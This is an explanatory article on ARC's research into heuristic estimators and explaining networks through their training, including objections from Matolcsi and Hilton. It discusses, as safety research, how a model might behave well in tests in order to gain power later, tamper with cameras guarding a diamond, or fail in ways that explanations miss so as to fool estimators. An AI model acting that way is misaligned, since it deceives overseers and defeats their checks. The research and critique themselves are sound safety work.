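ARC wants to watch training partly because of program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can see how. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input and someone obfuscates one of them, no efficient method can tell which one it was. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe this is possible. If someone obfuscated a network's weights thoroughly enough, no efficient analysis could learn more from them than from running the network.

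Christiano and colleagues describe what obfuscation could hide. One program always outputs 1. A second is identical except for an extra check that might make it output 0 on one particular input, but whether such an input exists depends on a mathematical puzzle that is infeasible to solve. After obfuscation, no efficient method, including a heuristic estimator, can distinguish the harmless program from one that has the bad input. So nobody can efficiently prove, from the code alone, that the harmless program always outputs 1. Sampling works as well as before, because obfuscation doesn't change any outputs.

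A record of how the program was produced makes the problem much easier. Someone with the original program and the random numbers used to scramble it can repeat the scrambling, confirm that it produces the same code, and then reason about the original. ARC hopes that a record of training could do the same for a network. Whenever the model learns something, such as a fact about refrigerants or a rule of thumb for the board game Go, the explaining algorithm would add it to the advice. If the model later used that fact in a harmful plan, the estimator would have the fact too. ARC considers it very loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest.

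Obfuscation only rules out a method that works on every possible set of weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate anything, and researchers have worked out a lot about small networks from their finished weights. Watching a network train might also fail. If the network learned to run a program that was already obfuscated in its training data, the original program would never appear during training, and neither the network nor the explaining algorithm would have an explanation of what that program does on untried inputs.

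### Valid arguments that mislead

Selectively chosen arguments can make a heuristic estimate badly wrong even if each argument is correct, whereas a proved bound holds regardless of what its author left out.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in the square root of each number from 101 to 120. Before calculating any roots, one could sensibly guess 4.5 for each digit, the average of 0 to 9, and therefore 90 for the sum. Learning that the digit for 101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78.

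Now suppose someone has calculated all the digits but shows the estimator only some of them. The last column gives the range that a proof could establish from the digits shown.

| Digits shown | Heuristic estimate | Proved range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 to 180 |
| The nine that are 5 or higher | 109.5 | 60 to 159 |
| The eleven that are below 5 | 58.5 | 18 to 99 |
| All twenty | 78 | 78 |

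Given the nine high digits, the estimate is worse than it was with no information, but the proved range is narrower and still contains the answer.

The effect grows with the number of terms. If a million terms are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1,000, but an estimator shown only the positive terms would estimate about 500,000. Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies in the appendix to their 2022 paper, but none works in general.

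One proposal is to let two debaters take turns, one arguing for a high estimate and the other for a low one. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. The first debater reveals a 2 each time and the second reveals a −1. After fifty turns each, the estimate is 50, because each of the first debater's arguments moves it twice as far. It would return close to 0 only if the debate continued until nearly every term was revealed. Proving bounds on the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but an adversary can keep moving the estimate back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

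Information about how the arguments were selected would improve the estimate. If the estimator had the information that the arguments reveal every digit of 5 or higher, it could use the fact that the other eleven are between 0 and 4, with an average of about 2. Its estimate would then be 60 + 22 = 82, which is close to the true value. But an estimator with no built-in assumptions about where its arguments came from can't make this correction.

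Christiano and colleagues think that selective arguments cause serious trouble only for "poorly behaved" quantities, though they have no definition that separates these from other quantities. If the trouble extended to quantities in general, they write, it would call the whole project into question. Networks do contain sums whose terms largely cancel, such as the sum of 32,768 terms behind each entry of the small transformer's leftover attention noise. An estimator that multiplies the matrices in full avoids the problem there because it includes every term, leaving none to select.

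Arguments could also be selective without anyone meaning to mislead. ARC wants to train models until the estimated probability of catastrophe is low. If the same pressure affected the search for explanations, the search would favour arguments that lower the estimate. Surprise accounting might reduce this risk by penalising an argument for each calculation it presents. Christiano and colleagues suggested this in 2024 for finding better arguments, but they said it would not stop an estimator from being fooled by bad ones.

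### Rules for combining arguments

The 2024 paper looks for rules that would force an estimator to treat its arguments sensibly. It starts from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if you know your estimate is probably too low, you should already have raised it.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. The first rule, iterated estimation, says that for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

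G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the digits example, an estimator given only the digit for 101 estimates 90.5. It should also predict that its estimate will be 90.5 after it is given the digit for 102, because it has no basis for predicting a change in either direction. Under the second rule, error orthogonality, the estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error and any other estimate it could make from the same arguments. Otherwise, it could use the other estimate to improve its answer.

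Such rules would help the estimator avoid counting the same consideration twice when two arguments overlap, but they would not stop selective arguments. The rules concern what the estimator expects, while the person choosing the digits already knows what the digits are. An estimator could correctly expect no change on average, obey both rules, and still move its estimate from 90 to 109.5.

The rules are also hard to use. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own future estimates as a special case, without making its other estimates any more sensible. So the researchers tried a more concrete test, which requires the errors to average zero over a known family of problems and to be uncorrelated with the estimates being combined. For one simple problem, the expected product of several normally distributed variables, they proved that finding the right linear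 combination of estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that no other efficient combination passes the test exactly.

A second problem was that a combination of estimates could pass the test and still give an impossible answer. The researchers combined three quick estimates of a table's permanent, one based on the row sums, one on the column sums and one on the sum of all the entries. For a 3 by 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros, the permanent and the first two estimates are 0, while the third estimate is about 0.008. The combination that passes the test subtracts a multiple of the third estimate, so its answer is negative, which is impossible for a table with no negative entries. Multiplying the first two estimates and dividing by the third never gives a negative answer for such tables, but it fails the test. Christiano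 and colleagues concluded that the test was not an adequate substitute for the original rules, and they had no replacement they found satisfactory.

Cumulant propagation has a similar flaw. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and that nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z. Presuming that it is 0 gives

average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2,

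although a square can't be negative. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could justify such defaults in special cases but had no efficient general method.

No one has proved that any efficient estimator satisfies all the rules ARC would like. ARC may not need an estimator that handles arbitrary arguments about arbitrary quantities. Its method for wide random networks has proven guarantees and takes no outside arguments. For trained networks, however, the estimator will need advice, and ARC will need a way to ensure that the advice is good.

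### Advice that nobody can check

ARC does not require the estimator to verify its advice, for two reasons. If the train-and-explain conjecture holds for some kind of network, the estimates are accurate on average over training runs even without checking. ARC also thinks that some true advice has no short proof.

Suppose that a training algorithm tries an enormous number of random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. The explaining algorithm has access to the search history, which shows that the network is a lucky exception. But no structure in the weights explains the high average, so the explaining algorithm can only assert that the average is unusual, and the estimator has to accept that assertion without support.

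An estimator that couldn't rely on such assertions would need much longer. A network that takes a million bits to write down has 2^1,000,000 possible settings. If each setting behaved like an unrelated random function, the most extreme average would be nearly 1,200 standard deviations from the expected value. The squared error of an estimator that assumed a typical setting would then be about 1.4 million times larger than usual, which is roughly the number of bits. This is why ARC's version with checkable advice multiplies the estimator's permitted running time by the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, an estimate that would otherwise take an hour would take more than 100,000 years. ARC doesn't expect the extra factor to be practical.

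ARC's reasoning works well enough for a developer who runs the explaining algorithm and trusts that it ran correctly. It is much less useful to a regulator or customer who receives the weights and the advice from someone else. They would have to trust the developer or repeat the training, whereas they could check a compact proof themselves, regardless of who supplied it. In the proofs about networks that combine reorderings, even wrong labels from an untrusted source could only weaken the bound.

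### What to leave unexplained

Matolcsi's main objection concerns what an explanation should cover. GPT-2 tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and the reasons for that lie in history, not in the network. An explaining algorithm has to take such facts as given. But if it also took as given that the model behaves well in tests, it could miss a model that does so in order to gain power later. So the algorithm has to start looking for reasons somewhere between these two cases.

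ARC planned to give the explaining algorithm limited compute and a score that rewards explaining the most important things first, instead of drawing an explicit line between what it must explain and what it can leave out. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can design such a score. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the algorithm could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches the facts that would reveal deception. If the score rewards only explanations that the model itself knows, someone has to define what a model knows, and that idea makes little sense for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number.

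He sees a related problem with explanations that appeal to goals. We expect to find food in a shop because competent people have the job of putting it there, and we rarely need to know more. Similarly, we might explain why cameras show a diamond by saying that the AI guarding it is competent and wants them to show it. This explanation would be equally true if the AI had stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras.

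In the discussion of Matolcsi's objections, one commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a version of this problem. Reducing a network's errors determines which facts it memorises and which it derives from general rules, without anyone having to specify them. The commenter argued that a good score for explanations could follow the same choices, so it would not treat deception as a brute fact if the model doesn't. Matolcsi was not convinced, because training has to store only what improves performance, whereas an explanation has to expose deception even when this explains no additional performance, without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

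Jacob Hilton of ARC first replied that the best case for the research didn't depend on the full plan. He thought a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. After more thought, he conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" that no realistic safety application could avoid the problem, because realistic models learn from real-world data. The only exception he and others had found was estimating the probability of an event when both the event and the inputs are precisely defined, and they did not find it very compelling. Hilton still thought Matolcsi's problem was no harder than formalising heuristic explanations. He expected it to become more concrete once such explanations existed, but agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

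By 2026 ARC had a partial answer, which treats the model and the world differently. Training has optimised the model to look good, so it might deceive us, but the world normally isn't optimised to do that. An estimator may therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, as long as it works out mechanistically what the model does with those requests. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown mean. The estimator uses samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the model's average output from the weights. This can be more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging its outputs.

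This addresses the facts about what users ask, but the model's own knowledge of the world is inside its weights, where the estimator can't simply treat it as part of nature. ARC had spent very little time on the details, though it thought the problem had become a series of well-defined technical questions. ARC also has a separate idea for detecting deception, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. In 2026 nobody had managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture, and work on it was mostly on hold.

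Matolcsi put the chance of ARC's full plan succeeding at about zero, while ARC's researchers usually said 10 to 20 percent. If a single method explained several small networks doing different tasks, he would be extremely impressed and would have some hope of explaining realistic models.

### Probabilities of one in a billion

Hilton said one of the objections that worried him most was that small estimates could get "lost in the noise". The estimate for the transformer that picks the largest of ten numbers was off by only 0.002 percentage points. That is excellent for estimating accuracy, but it is 20,000 times as large as a probability of one in a billion. At a billion requests a day, an estimator with an error of one in a million could not distinguish a model that fails once a day from one that fails 500 times a day. The estimator might even give a negative probability. Rounding that up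 to zero would make it a valid probability, but would discard any information the estimate contained about the risk.

Errors do less damage if the estimator multiplies probabilities, as in ARC's example of a detector with three independent conditions. If each condition holds on one input in a thousand, the probability of failure is one in a billion. An estimator that overestimates each rate by 10 percent overestimates the probability of failure by 33 percent, which is good enough for most purposes.

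A missed connection between the conditions does far more harm and can be very hard to detect. If one input in ten million triggers all three at once, each condition's rate rises only from 0.001 to 0.0010001, and the model's accuracy can fall by no more than 0.00001 percentage points. An explanation that left this out would look nearly perfect by either measure, but the model would fail about a hundred times as often as estimated.

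Christiano and colleagues found the same problem in a physical example. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions, and we want to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left later. If we assume that the balls are independent, this probability is extremely close to 50 percent after 20 seconds, and the remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. However, there is a tiny chance that all fifteen balls start out moving almost exactly parallel to the line between the two halves, so they stay on the left and may never collide. After t seconds, this chance is roughly proportional to 1/t¹⁵, which shrinks much more slowly. If we ignore constant factors and assume that the exponential bias falls by a factor of e every second, then after 100 seconds that bias is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while the chance of parallel motion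 is about 10⁻³⁰. The estimate of 50 percent is still accurate, but the estimated bias is more than ten trillion times too small.

Anyone who notices the parallel paths can add them to the estimate, so ARC's answer is again to search for structure, especially structure that matters to the rare event. When Matolcsi worked there, ARC often assumed it had a reliable but slow catastrophe detector. Treating the model and the detector as one large network would let the explaining algorithm work backwards from the detector's output to the parts of the model that could set it off. That could direct the search to the shared trigger in the three-condition example, even though the trigger hardly affects accuracy. Matolcsi said ARC had no actual plan for working backwards like this. Hilton reported that Paul Christiano, who had led ARC's theoretical work, still seemed to think the difficulties could be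 overcome.

Training on the estimate would make such omissions more likely to matter. A model can get a low estimate by being safe or by failing in a way that the explanation misses, and training would reward both. ARC hopes that updating the advice during training will prevent this. For that to work on failures as rare as one in a billion, the explaining algorithm would have to track changes during training in details that barely affect the model's ordinary performance.
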